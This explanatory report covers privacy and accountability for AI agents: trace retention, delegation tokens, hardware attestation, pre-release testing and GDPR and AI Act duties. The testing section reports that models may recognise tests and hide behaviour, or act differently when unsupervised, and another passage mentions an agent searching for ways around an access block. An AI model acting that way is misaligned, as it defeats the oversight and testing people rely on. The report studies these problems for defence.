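European regulators accept key destruction as erasure only under certain conditions. In *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, treats encrypted personal data as still personal. It warns that destroying the key protects the data only until someone breaks the encryption, and does not help if the key has already leaked. After an erasure request, nobody should be able to identify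 the person from what remains by any means reasonably likely to be used. An entry that meets this test may stay in the chain so that others can verify the remaining entries.

The EDPB most favours "perfectly hiding" commitments, which are useless once the original data and the random value are gone. A commitment made with an ordinary hash is slightly weaker because it relies on attackers having limited computing power. The guidelines are less clear on hashes. One passage includes keyed hashes among the better ways to record data on a blockchain, while another advises against recording hashed personal data there at all. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) also declined requests to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant.

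Parts of the guidelines do not apply to a chain that one organisation runs for itself, as many companies would for their agents' logs. Such a company usually also controls the encrypted contents, so it can delete both the contents and the key, which leaves a regulator less to question.

### Who may open the trace

Access to a trace can vary in how much detail a person sees and how many records they can open. Chan and colleagues distinguish summary statistics, records without identities, and fully identifiable records. A reader might be able to open all records, only those that match an approved search, or only specified records after giving a compelling reason. Chan and colleagues suggest that an independent adjudicator could approve requests for access when an investigation concerns a particular user.

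Each time someone opens a trace, the software should record who opened it, which entries they read and why. This discourages browsing but slows urgent investigations. It also makes unknown problems harder to find, because an investigator cannot request particular records before knowing where the problem is.

A court order may override technical limits on access. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that, with Agent Flight Recorder, an auditor who obtains a group's key through a subpoena can read every event in the group.

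Users may also object to reviewers they did not expect. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action, filed in September 2026, over claims that reviewers at outside companies read ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. Users themselves often have no convenient way to see what an agent did. Navaie recommends a plain-language page that shows what the agent planned and did, where the data went and when each item will expire.

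### Looking for patterns across many users

Reviewers can answer audit questions about general patterns of agent use without reading individual traces. *Clio* (2024) describes a system Anthropic built for this. A small model summarises each conversation and removes identifying details. The system then groups similar summaries, discards small groups and describes the rest. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), the minimum group size might be 50 conversations, and another model then grades each description from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

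None of these steps guarantees privacy. A model can overlook an identifying detail, and someone who submitted 49 conversations similar to a real one might bring the group up to a minimum of 50. *CLIOPATRA* presents an attack that extracts private information from Clio's output.

*Urania* (2025) describes a successor with a formal differential privacy guarantee. It uses a language model to extract keywords, then adds controlled noise when it groups conversations and publishes counts. The guarantee does not depend on the model recognising private details. But rare behaviour tends to disappear from the results, and an auditor may need to find a single serious disclosure. Neither this system nor its predecessor could settle a complaint about one email.

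### A two-layer record for the Lisbon report

The office assistant's employer could combine several of these measures by keeping a detailed trace for a short time and a small audit record for longer. The periods below are examples, and the law may require different ones.

| | Detailed trace | Audit record |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | The request, all tool results, drafts and the final email | Run identifier, times, tools, dates searched in each source, rules applied, recipient, results of fixed checks, and a commitment to the email |
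| Protection | Encrypted with a key used only for this run | Readable, in a hash chain that an outside witness can check |
| Who can read it | The employee. An investigator can open specified entries after an independent person approves a written reason | The employee and the company's auditors, but not the employee's manager |
| How long it lasts | 30 days, or until the end of any dispute that begins within that time | One year |

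Each fixed check records the result of a comparison. For this run, the checks could record whether the assistant opened any source outside its permissions, whether every payment in the report fell within the trip, and whether the email contained anything that only the employee may read. The audit record would also list everyone who opened the trace and why.

After 30 days, the company deletes the trace, its key and its copy of the commitment's random value. An auditor can still establish that the report went only to finance and which dates the assistant searched in the bank records. Other questions become harder or impossible to answer:

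| Question after 30 days | What the auditor can still establish |
|---|---|
| Did the assistant see the clinic appointment? | That it searched that week's calendar. The appointment may since have changed or disappeared |
| Did the email mention the pharmacy payment? | What the automatic check reported, but not whether the check was right |
| Did harmless details in the email together reveal something private? | Nothing, unless one of the fixed checks covered that combination |
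| Why did the assistant open the bank records? | That the task permitted it, but not what led the model to do so |
| Did the run break a rule that the company wrote later? | An answer only if the audit record contains every field the rule needs |

The employee could preserve some of this evidence by saving the random value before the trace expires. If someone in finance mentioned the pharmacy payment three months later, the employee could combine that value with finance's copy of the email and check the result against the commitment. A match would prove that the assistant had sent exactly that text.

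## What would justify trusting an agent, and how can others know whose it is?

An audit record helps after an agent has acted, but people must decide beforehand whether to rely on the agent. In the online shop's case, the employee decides whether to hand the redelivery to the support agent. The shop decides whether to run such agents and what they may open. The courier decides whether to act on a request from software it does not control. The customer in hospital makes none of these decisions, although the agents read and share the customer's data.

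| Party | Evidence it can obtain | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Employee (the user) | The finished work, a list of the agent's actions, past experience | Disclosures that cause no visible problem |
| Shop (runs the agent) | Test results, full logs, permission settings | What other companies do with the data |
| Courier (receives the request) | The request and any signed proof that comes with it | What the agent read beforehand |
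| Customer (the data is about them) | Whatever the shop publishes or provides on request | Often, that an agent was involved at all |

The courier has to act on very little information. It needs to know whose agent is calling and whether that person allowed the agent to do this.

### How a person passes limited authority to an agent

Many people give an agent their own password. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, criticises this practice in its August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, because a service may then struggle to distinguish the agent from the person. The agent also gets all of that person's rights, and the service's log shows only the person's name.

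*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative that lets a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person permitted the action. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind buttons such as "Log in with Google". It relies on tokens, small pieces of signed data that a service can check.

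Suppose the courier opens an online service that agents can call directly, and the shop's support agent passes the redelivery to a booking agent.

1. Employee 27 logs in. The shop's login service signs a token that identifies the employee.
2. The login service signs another token that identifies the support agent and describes it.
3. At 14:20 the employee signs a delegation token. It allows the support agent to read the address and delivery status of order 5512 and to change the delivery date once. It expires at 15:00 and contains hashes of the other two tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different person or agent.
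4. The support agent signs a narrower token for the booking agent, which may only change the date of order 5512, once, before 14:40.
5. At 14:32 the booking agent sends the courier the new date and the chain of tokens.

South and colleagues concentrate on the delegation from a person to an agent. Step 4 adds the rule that each further agent receives no more than its parent had. If A₁ is the set of actions the support agent may take and A₂ the set the booking agent may take, and t₁ and t₂ are the times their tokens expire, then

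A₂ ⊆ A₁ and t₂ ≤ t₁

The courier can check this rule itself. If the booking agent presented a token that also allowed a refund, the courier would refuse the refund, because the employee never gave the support agent that power. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that cryptography can prevent delegation from expanding permissions, but that a model may have chosen the original permissions. Every token in a chain can therefore be valid even if the model chose those permissions badly.

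| What the courier checks | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Signatures | The employee and the support agent each signed their part, and nobody has changed it |
| Origin | The login service belongs to the shop, which has a contract with the courier |
| Permission | Every token in the chain allows a new date for order 5512 |
| Time | The request arrived before 14:40, and nobody had withdrawn the permission |

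The courier cannot verify that the customer wanted the new date, that the support agent read only what it needed, or that the employee thought about the token before signing it. If the booking agent wrote "customer in hospital until Thursday" in a field for delivery notes, every check would still pass. The courier could prevent that leak by not offering that field.

A token can also describe an agent's limitations. South and colleagues give the example of a doctor's agent that can read only text. It logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials, cannot process a specialist's video assessment, and recommends a treatment without taking the video into account. If the agent had presented a token describing this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

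South and colleagues suggest that people describe an agent's permissions in ordinary language, a model turn the description into formal rules, and the person check the result. They recommend rules about resources, such as folders and databases, because software can list those more easily than all the tasks an agent might attempt. The person's check is the weak point, because people readily approve what an agent shows them.

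### Stolen tokens and shared limits

Many tokens work for anyone who holds them. NIST warns that people leave such tokens in configuration files and logs, and it recommends short-lived tokens that work with only one service. Proof of possession adds further protection by tying the token to a private key. The booking agent would have to sign its request with that key, so a thief who copied only the token could not use it. NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting tokens in September.

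Even when each token is narrowed, several agents can together exceed the original limit. Suppose an employee may spend €100 and the support agent gives two other agents tokens worth €100 each. Neither token exceeds its parent's limit, but together the agents could spend €200. *Provable Authority* (2026) addresses this by reserving each amount against a shared total before issuing a single-use credential. The paper also describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user's signed authorisation includes a hash of the transaction, so an agent cannot reuse the authorisation for a different purchase.

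Narrow tokens also do not prevent information from leaking between agents through combinations of individually permitted actions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called Bounded Agents that records the session's history and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. Like information-flow control, it can only block a combination that someone has foreseen.

Withdrawing permission is also harder with a chain. If the employee cancels the support agent's token, the booking agent's token should stop working too. But the booking agent may also be working for another employee. Under VERA, another system in the survey, a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of permission remains valid. Cancelling a token prevents further requests but does not recall data the agent has already sent.

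### Whose agent is it?

An agent identifier can refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that internet engineers discussed this distinction at a standards meeting in San Francisco because existing protocols have often blurred it. In the shop's case, the courier could use the software's identifier to block a faulty version of the booking agent, and the shop could use the running copy's identifier to find the disputed run in its logs. Copies may exist for only a few minutes, so giving each one a permanent credential is impractical.

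Some agents already identify themselves. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, led by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs every web request it sends and the internet company Cloudflare checks such signatures for the websites it serves. The signature proves that a request came from OpenAI's agent, but not who the user is or whether the user allowed the request.

Companies already disagree in court about whether agents must identify themselves. According to the National Law Review, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's agent broke the rules for the header that tells a website what software is visiting.

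If OpenAI's agent had signed its requests with an identifier in the Medicare incident, Services Australia could have searched its own logs for them and known whom to call, instead of depending on OpenAI to report the access. But the agency would have had to check those logs, and an agent that searches for ways around a block may also find a way to send unsigned requests. Identifiers offer more protection when a service refuses requests without them, which a public website can rarely do.

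Even a service that can identify an agent perfectly must still decide whether to grant it access, because the identity layer will show who is making a request but not whether to accept it (Reyzelman, 2026, *Intent, Not Identity*).

### The state of the standards

NIST has run an initiative on agent standards since February 2026. It supports voluntary, industry-led standards, encourages open protocols that let agents work together, and researches agents' identity and security (NIST, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). It has not yet produced a standard that the courier could use to decide what to demand from an unfamiliar agent.

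Work on agent identity is at an early stage, as NIST's questions in February show. In a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, whether it should depend on particular hardware, and how to issue and revoke an agent's keys. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to a notice for a conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In November the project to demonstrate working solutions was still at the planning stage. NIST has meanwhile published advice, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

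Agents inside one company are the easier case. NIST says companies can already use OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE, a system for identifying software, and also points to newer proposals for passing narrower permissions along a chain. The planned project does not cover external agents from untrusted sources, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Excluding them makes the project more manageable but leaves out the situation in which a service most needs help. NIST also considers consumer agents an unsolved problem, because a shop or bank does not control its customers' software. It expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one.

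Governments have the same difficulty with their own AI agents. In August, US intelligence official Doug Cossa said federal agencies had no unified way to establish an agent's identity, as reported in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Bengio and colleagues describe guidance from China's internet regulator that calls for a central platform where anyone checking an agent could look up its developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates.

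### Do identifiers make people easier to track?

If an agent uses the same identifier at different services, that identifier can also be used to track the person the agent works for. Flanagan fears that services could link an agent's visits the way advertisers link visits to websites, and learn more than advertisers do. A list of airline websites shows that someone may be planning a trip, whereas an agent's instructions might reveal the person's medical condition, spending limit and a job interview they are hiding from their employer.

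The objection is strongest against tokens that include the user's goal. South and colleagues suggest sharing a summary of the goal so that a service can direct the agent to the right place. That may save time, but it gives the service information it would not get from an ordinary customer. The courier needs an order number and a date, but a summary of why the shop wants the new date could disclose the hospital stay.

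Flanagan argues that a service can often verify an agent's authority without learning who granted it. The courier has a contract with the shop, so it needs proof that the shop authorized the request, but it doesn't need employee 27's name. The token could contain a random number, different for each task, that only the shop can match to the employee. If a dispute arose, the courier would give the shop the number.

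People who use their own agents have no employer to vouch for them, but they could use verifiable credentials, which South and colleagues discuss as an alternative to ordinary login tokens. An issuer, such as a bank or a government, signs several facts about a person, and the person's agent reveals only the ones a service needs. For example, the agent could prove that its user is over 18 without giving a name or birth date. With ordinary login tokens, a central provider may be able to log which services the agent visits. Verifiable credentials can avoid this but, according to South and colleagues, lack the mature software that login systems have for renewing and revoking access.

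These techniques reduce tracking only if services accept them. If an agent proves its user's age anonymously but then enters the user's name, home address and card number, the user gains little privacy. A service that benefits from tracking may demand a permanent identifier when a temporary one would do. The objection is therefore a good argument against using a single identifier for all purposes, but a weak one against requiring an agent to prove its authority for a particular task.

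### Proving which software is running

A signed request proves who holds a key, but the company that holds it could have changed the agent's software. Hardware attestation lets a server prove which software it is running. The process typically works like this:

1. The manufacturer places a private key in a chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. The result is called a measurement.
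3. A user's device sends the server a random number.
4. The chip signs the measurement together with that number, which prevents the server from replaying an old answer.
5. The device checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved versions. If they match, it encrypts the user's data so that only the attested server can read it.

Apple built Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, around this idea to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple promises that the servers use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it, that its own staff cannot see the data, and that an attacker cannot direct a chosen person's requests to a compromised server. It publishes the server software for researchers to inspect, and a user's device sends data only to servers whose measurements appear in a public log. Google announced a similar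 service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on protected hardware, and Google promises that nobody but the user, not even Google, can see the data.

These promises are stronger than a privacy policy because the device won't send data if the check fails. But a measurement proves only that the software matches a published version. Somebody has to examine that version to confirm that it deletes the data, and few users could do this themselves.

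The proof also depends on the chip being secure. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems, in some cases including the keys used for attestation. The attack did not target Apple's servers, which use Apple's own chips. The attack matters for any service whose users are expected to trust the hardware instead of the operator, because the operator has physical access.

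Attestation also does not show whether the agent has good judgement. If the office assistant ran in a private cloud, the employee could be confident that the cloud's operator did not read the bank records. The assistant could still include the pharmacy payment in its email to finance, even if the server worked exactly as designed, and the private cloud would not protect the email's contents after it arrived. The agents in GapLeak would have disclosed the same data on attested hardware.

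Attestation helps others judge an agent if it links the running software to a tested version. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) describes a short-lived identity tied to the signature of the agent's current code and model. If the shop replaced the model, the old identity would stop working, and the courier would know that earlier test results might no longer apply. Nvidia's agent safety platform addresses the same need with optional hardware monitoring of an agent's identity and authority, according to Jadhav's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (2026).

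### What tests before release can show

A high average score can hide a failure that happens every time in one rare situation. Suppose 0.3% of the shop's redeliveries involve a customer with a health note, and the support agent always discloses the note but handles every other delivery perfectly. Its score is 99.7%. If the shop tests 1,000 deliveries chosen at random, the probability that none of them includes a health note is

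(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The agent would then get a perfect score about one time in 20. More generally, if an agent passes all of *n* independent trials, the highest failure rate *p* still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* is roughly 3/n.

| Trials with no failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures at that rate in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
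| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. But for a shop that makes 100,000 deliveries a year, 1,000 clean trials cannot rule out 300 disclosures a year.

The formula also requires trials that are independent and resemble real use. Running 50 scenarios 20 times each gives 1,000 trials, but if the agent's behaviour depends almost entirely on the scenario, they provide little more evidence than 50 trials would, and the limit rises to about 6%. Real use may involve other agents. Jenkins and colleagues warn that agents behave differently when chained together than when tested alone, so a test of the support agent may not predict what it passes to the booking agent.

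Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, which weakens the inference further. Bengio and colleagues list this awareness among the tendencies that now make safety testing difficult, because a model that recognises a test may hide abilities or behaviour it would show elsewhere. Suppose the support agent's model recognised 900 of 1,000 trials as tests. In the worst case, those 900 provide no evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The other 100, all without failures, are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%, ten times the original limit. Testers also cannot be sure which trials the model recognised, since it may not mention recognising them.

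More realistic tests help. Bengio and colleagues describe Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one model creates long, realistic situations for another, and further models select the most worrying results for people to review. The UK AI Security Institute has also used Petri. A search like this can find the health-note failure much faster than random sampling because it can try many deliveries with sensitive notes. It cannot estimate how often the failure will happen in practice, because its test cases are chosen to provoke failures. A shop would need both a targeted search and a random sample of real runs.

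### Should an agent earn more freedom?

One response to these limits is to give an agent little freedom at first and more as its record grows. Bengio and colleagues describe an approach from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, called "progressive autonomy deployment", in which agents start under mandatory human oversight and automatically lose autonomy when the system detects a security problem. At the shop, an employee might approve every booking for the first 3,000 deliveries. If all those bookings were correct, the plausible error rate would be at most 0.1%, and the shop could let the agent make routine bookings alone.

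The argument for this approach is that real work provides better evidence than a laboratory test, because it includes the shop's actual customers as well as mistakes nobody thought to test for. Gradual expansion also saves human attention for new or risky actions, which helps prevent approval fatigue.

But an agent's record contains only the failures that somebody noticed, so an agent that leaked private facts could still have a record of 3,000 apparent successes. The record also covers work done under supervision, and an agent might behave differently once the employee stops checking. If the shop installs a new model, the old record is for different software. A good record with delivery dates is little evidence that the agent will handle refunds well.

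Fixed limits avoid these problems because they do not depend on predicting the agent's behaviour. An agent that cannot open customer notes cannot disclose them, however many deliveries it has completed. But fixed limits also block useful work, even when the agent has performed well. Employees who find them too restrictive may give the agent their own passwords, which removes the limits.

The better choice depends on whether people would notice a mistake and could undo it. The shop can reasonably let the agent earn more freedom to change delivery dates, because customers report errors and the courier can correct them. It should keep a fixed limit on sending health information, because the customer may never learn of the disclosure and nobody can take it back. If the shop gives the agent more freedom, it needs rules for withdrawing it. Jenkins and colleagues ask who should have the authority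 to suspend an agent's approval and what evidence should justify restoring it after an update.

The shop also has a reason to judge the agent trustworthy, because letting it work alone saves staff time, while the customer is the one harmed if it discloses their information. An independent tester could examine the agent without having that incentive. The customer would still depend on the shop to commission the test and act on the result, unless the law required it to do so.

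## What do data protection and AI laws require?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a company that uses the office assistant just as it would if a clerk opened the same mail and bank records. It has no special rules for AI agents, and neither does the largely similar UK version. Regulators have therefore published non-binding guidance on how the existing legal duties apply.

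The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* is part of a January 2026 report. According to NAVEX's *Key data protection considerations for agentic AI in the UK*, the ICO told organisations not to treat the report as guidance or formal expectations. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, calls its 71-page *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) an introductory study, though it is the most detailed of the texts. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, the PCPD (2026), issued guidance in August under the territory's privacy law. The law firm Linklaters notes that this guidance is not law but indicates what the regulator considers compliant.

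| | ICO (UK) | AEPD (Spain) | PCPD (Hong Kong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Early thinking, not binding | Guidance, not binding | Guidance, not binding |
| Who answers for the agent | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation |
| What the agent may open | Only information the organisation can justify | Only data the purpose needs, with limits set in the design | Only information and systems set aside for a specific purpose |
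| What to log | Enough to trace how the agent used personal data | Data processed, sources opened and services used | Operations, times, tools, data accessed and reasons for decisions |
| People using agents privately | Discusses personal assistants and their suppliers | Outside its scope | Five of nine recommendations apply |

### Who is the controller?

Under the GDPR, the controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. If the employee's company provides the office assistant for expense reports, the company is the controller. The assistant's vendor is normally a processor, and so is an outside language model service that receives the employee's data for the task.

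AEPD works out these roles by asking what they would be if a person did the agent's job. A car rental firm that sends an employee's bill to their employer is a controller in its own right, whether a clerk or an AI agent requests the bill. If the agent looks up a train timetable and the timetable service cannot link the request to anyone, the service has no data protection role.

This method is harder to apply when the agent chooses its own services. The controller has to document where data goes and who receives it, but the assistant might send a merchant's name to an unlisted search service during a run. AEPD suggests a list of approved services, so that the company can check their contracts before the agent uses them. It also warns that an agent might accept a website's terms or give consent on the user's behalf, creating a legal relationship the user doesn't know about.

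The company remains responsible even when an employee approves the assistant's email. AEPD describes a temptation to blame the human supervisor for failures caused by the system's design. In the online shop example, the employee approved the hospital detail, but the shop had designed an agent that put customer notes in a message to the courier.

People who use an assistant for their own household budget have no controller duties under the GDPR, because it exempts purely personal activities, but the company that supplies the assistant still does. Hong Kong's guidance, by contrast, asks individual users to limit the data they give an agent, keep it accurate and secure, delete it in time and get consent before reusing it for new purposes.

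### A legal basis for each source

A controller needs a legal basis, such as consent, a legal obligation or a legitimate interest, for every use of personal data. In an example from the AEPD, an organisation that replaces its travel administrator with an agent needs no new basis if the agent uses the same data and services.

An administrator would receive the receipts an employee hands over, but the office assistant searches the employee's mailbox and private bank account. The company might rely on its legitimate interest in checking expenses, but then it has to show that the search is necessary and that the employee's interests do not outweigh its own. That would be difficult to show for a whole bank account if a statement for one card would be enough.

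Consent is also a doubtful basis, because employees may feel unable to refuse their employer. The company could make the choice more genuine by letting employees upload their receipts instead. But an employee cannot consent for a colleague whose messages are in the same mailbox.

Using health data requires an additional justification, and the clinic appointment is clearly health data. The pharmacy payment might be too. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that the details customers enter when ordering pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even if the medicines need no prescription. A card payment that shows only the pharmacy's name reveals less, so the ruling does not settle whether it is health data.

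The ICO warns that an agent may infer such sensitive data even when its purpose does not involve any. It advises organisations to assess this possibility in advance, then either justify the inference and tell people about it, or restrict the agent technically. For an expense report, restricting the agent is the better option, because the finance team has no use for health data and the company would struggle to justify collecting it.

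### Purpose and data minimisation

The ICO identifies a risk that organisations may define purposes so broadly that they cover everything an agent might do. For example, a company could describe the assistant's purpose as "helping employees with administration", which would cover almost anything in the mailbox. "Reconciling the costs of approved business trips" is narrow enough for the company to check whether a particular search falls within it. If the assistant then stored the names of restaurants the employee had visited to suggest venues for client dinners, the company would have to show that this new purpose was compatible with the first, or find a separate basis for it.

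The organisations and experts the ICO consulted disagreed on how to apply data minimisation to agents. Many wanted users to choose in advance what an agent may open, and some suggested expanding access as the agent proves reliable. Others preferred to give the agent more context from the start to help it learn and personalise its work. The ICO itself says organisations should not grant access just because information might be useful later.

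An agent often discovers what is relevant only by looking, but data can still be minimised by limiting what each step reveals. AEPD gives the example of a guest list. To find out whether an employee is invited to an event, an agent could download the whole list and process everyone's name, or it could ask the organiser whether that one person is on it. Similarly, the company could let the assistant choose its own steps but connect it to a bank service that returns only hotel and taxi payments on one card for the four days of the trip.

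### People who write to the user

Suppose a colleague emails the employee about sharing a taxi in Lisbon and mentions that her father is seriously ill. The assistant finds the message when it searches for taxi receipts. The company has now processed personal data about the colleague and her father, neither of whom chose to use the assistant.

The GDPR normally requires a controller that obtains people's data from a source other than themselves to inform them within a month. If this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, the controller must instead protect them in other ways, such as by publishing a notice. The ICO calls using people's information without their knowledge "invisible processing" and points out that it can prevent them from exercising their rights. The AEPD adds that if an organisation sends personal data to an outside AI service, it must inform both the agent's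 users and the people the data is about.

A published notice might satisfy the exception, but the colleague is unlikely to look for one before sending an email. She would see a notice in the employee's email signature only after the employee had emailed her. If the assistant had no access to messages between colleagues, there would be nothing to explain to her.

On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission disclosed that several companies had planned to train AI models on data extracted from private message services through agents or similar tools (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026). After extensive discussions with the regulator, the companies committed not to do so.

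Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many global technology companies on behalf of the EU because their European headquarters are in Ireland. It considers training on private communications a serious intrusion on users and non-users, and says the practice does not comply with the GDPR. It stressed that people who write to an agent's user probably don't know the agent exists. Several companies have committed not to train on special category data, which includes health data, but discussions on this continue.

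These commitments could protect people who would never have found a setting to opt out of training, including those who write to a user but have no account of their own. But the commitments are harder for outsiders to check because the statement does not name the companies. They also do not stop an agent from reading private messages to complete a task. The regulator says it will monitor compliance and take further action where necessary, and that it is still assessing other risks from agents.

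The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which the regulator tries to influence products before their launch. These early discussions can prevent harm that a later investigation could only punish. However, a commitment made in them does not give other companies legal reasoning to follow, as a published decision would.

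### Access to the assistant's records

People have a right to a copy of the personal data a controller holds about them, normally within a month. For the office assistant, that could include data in its memory, stored prompts and logs as well as in the finished report. The AEPD therefore expects organisations to choose systems that can find, correct and erase a person's data in memory and logs.

The colleague could ask the company whether the assistant had used her email. In *Pankki S* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a bank customer had a right to know when and why the bank had consulted his data, but not which employees had done so, unless he needed their names to exercise his rights. By the same reasoning, the colleague could ask for the date and purpose of the assistant's search, but might not learn who had requested the expense report. The company can answer only if its log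 links the search to her message.

The right to correction can also be hard to uphold. The ICO describes a lettings company whose agent judges a potential tenant using incorrect information. If the agent gathered data from many sources and drew its own conclusions, the company may not be able to find the original mistake or everything that followed from it, and correcting one record would not change those conclusions.

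A controller may keep data that it needs for a legal obligation or a legal claim, even when someone asks for its erasure. The company could keep the hotel receipt for its accounts but delete the colleague's remark about her father. Deleting that remark from a protected log requires the technical preparation described earlier, such as a separate key for each run.

### When does an agent make a decision about someone?

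Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made without meaningful human involvement if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Preparing an expense report does not meet this test. If a second agent in finance rejected a €15 taxi fare, the effect would probably be too small. If that agent judged the claim fraudulent and the company automatically suspended the employee, Article 22 would apply.

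The AEPD's criteria are whether a decision could significantly affect a person's circumstances or choices, have a long-lasting effect, or exclude or discriminate against people. Many harmful actions do not meet these criteria. An assistant that emails finance about the pharmacy payment has made no decision under Article 22, but it may still have violated the data minimisation principle.

A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a person formally approves it. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An employee who always accepts the finance agent's fraud rating may therefore not count as a safeguard. AEPD says reviewers need suitable qualifications, an explanation they can analyse and enough time for each case. Anthropic's test of approval prompts suggests that a button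 marked "approve" is weak evidence of such a review.

### Impact assessments and the "rule of 2"

A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The AEPD does not think using an agent always triggers this duty, because the risk depends on the task. An agent that summarises public events for employees poses much less risk than one that reads their bank records.

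The company should carry out a data protection impact assessment for the office assistant. EU guidelines list nine warning signs, and processing that shows two of them usually requires an assessment. The assistant shows at least four: it uses new technology, may handle health data, combines data from separate sources and processes data about employees, who are in a weak position to object.

AEPD also describes a "rule of 2", adapted from browser security. An agent should do at most two of these things without human supervision: process input the organisation does not control, access sensitive information, and act automatically. The office assistant as described so far breaks this rule because it reads emails from outsiders, opens bank records and sends a message that nobody checks.

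| What the company changes | How the assistant would then work |
|---|---|
| No unsupervised action | A person approves the report before it leaves |
| No sensitive information | The assistant sees receipts but no bank records |
| No uncontrolled input | The assistant reads only data from sources the company has verified |

AEPD presents the rule as a minimum for security and a starting point for privacy. The rule does not prevent ordinary oversharing, because an assistant could follow it by using only verified records and still send finance more information than finance needs.

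### What the AI Act requires in logs

The GDPR requires organisations to show that they comply, but it does not require them to log every run of an agent. It does require a register of processing activities, which describes general categories such as "travel expenses: payment data, shared with finance". This register would not show that the assistant had opened the clinic appointment.

The EU AI Act is more specific, but only for high-risk systems. Its *Article 12* requires that these systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring by the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

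Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that the Act prescribes no format or fields for other high-risk systems. Help Net Security adds that even if ordinary application logs capture everything an agent did, they may not prove six months later that nobody has changed them.

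Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months under Article 19, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, and deployers must do the same under Article 26(6), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Other laws, especially data protection law, may require a different period. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must also arrange competent human oversight and tell workers when they use such a system in the workplace.

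For a high-risk agent, a company could not delete every record after 30 days. The two-layer record proposed earlier might still comply if its longer-lasting audit record served the purposes in Article 12 on its own, since the Act does not require companies to log the full text of every email.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

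| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as machinery (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Even after those dates, the logging duties would not apply to the office assistant if it only prepared expense reports. Annex III covers AI for recruitment, for promotion and dismissal, and for monitoring or evaluating workers, but not for ordinary paperwork. The assistant would also not qualify as a safety component of a product, because the European Union clarified in the amendment that systems meant only for user assistance, automation or convenience do not serve a safety function.

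The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its intended use, not the sensitivity of the data it can open. An assistant with access to years of mail and bank records could therefore have no logging requirement, while a simple tool for ranking job applicants would have one. If the company used the assistant's findings to evaluate employees, the assistant could become high-risk. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, according to the law firm Paul Weiss, but they were not final when the amendment appeared in July.

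### Who must report an incident?

If the assistant sends the employee's bank statement to the wrong company, this is a personal data breach under the GDPR. The controller must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The controller must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A vendor acting as processor must inform the controller without undue delay. If the assistant discloses only the pharmacy payment, and only to a finance officer bound by confidentiality, the company might conclude that the risk is too low to require notification, but it would still have to document any breach.

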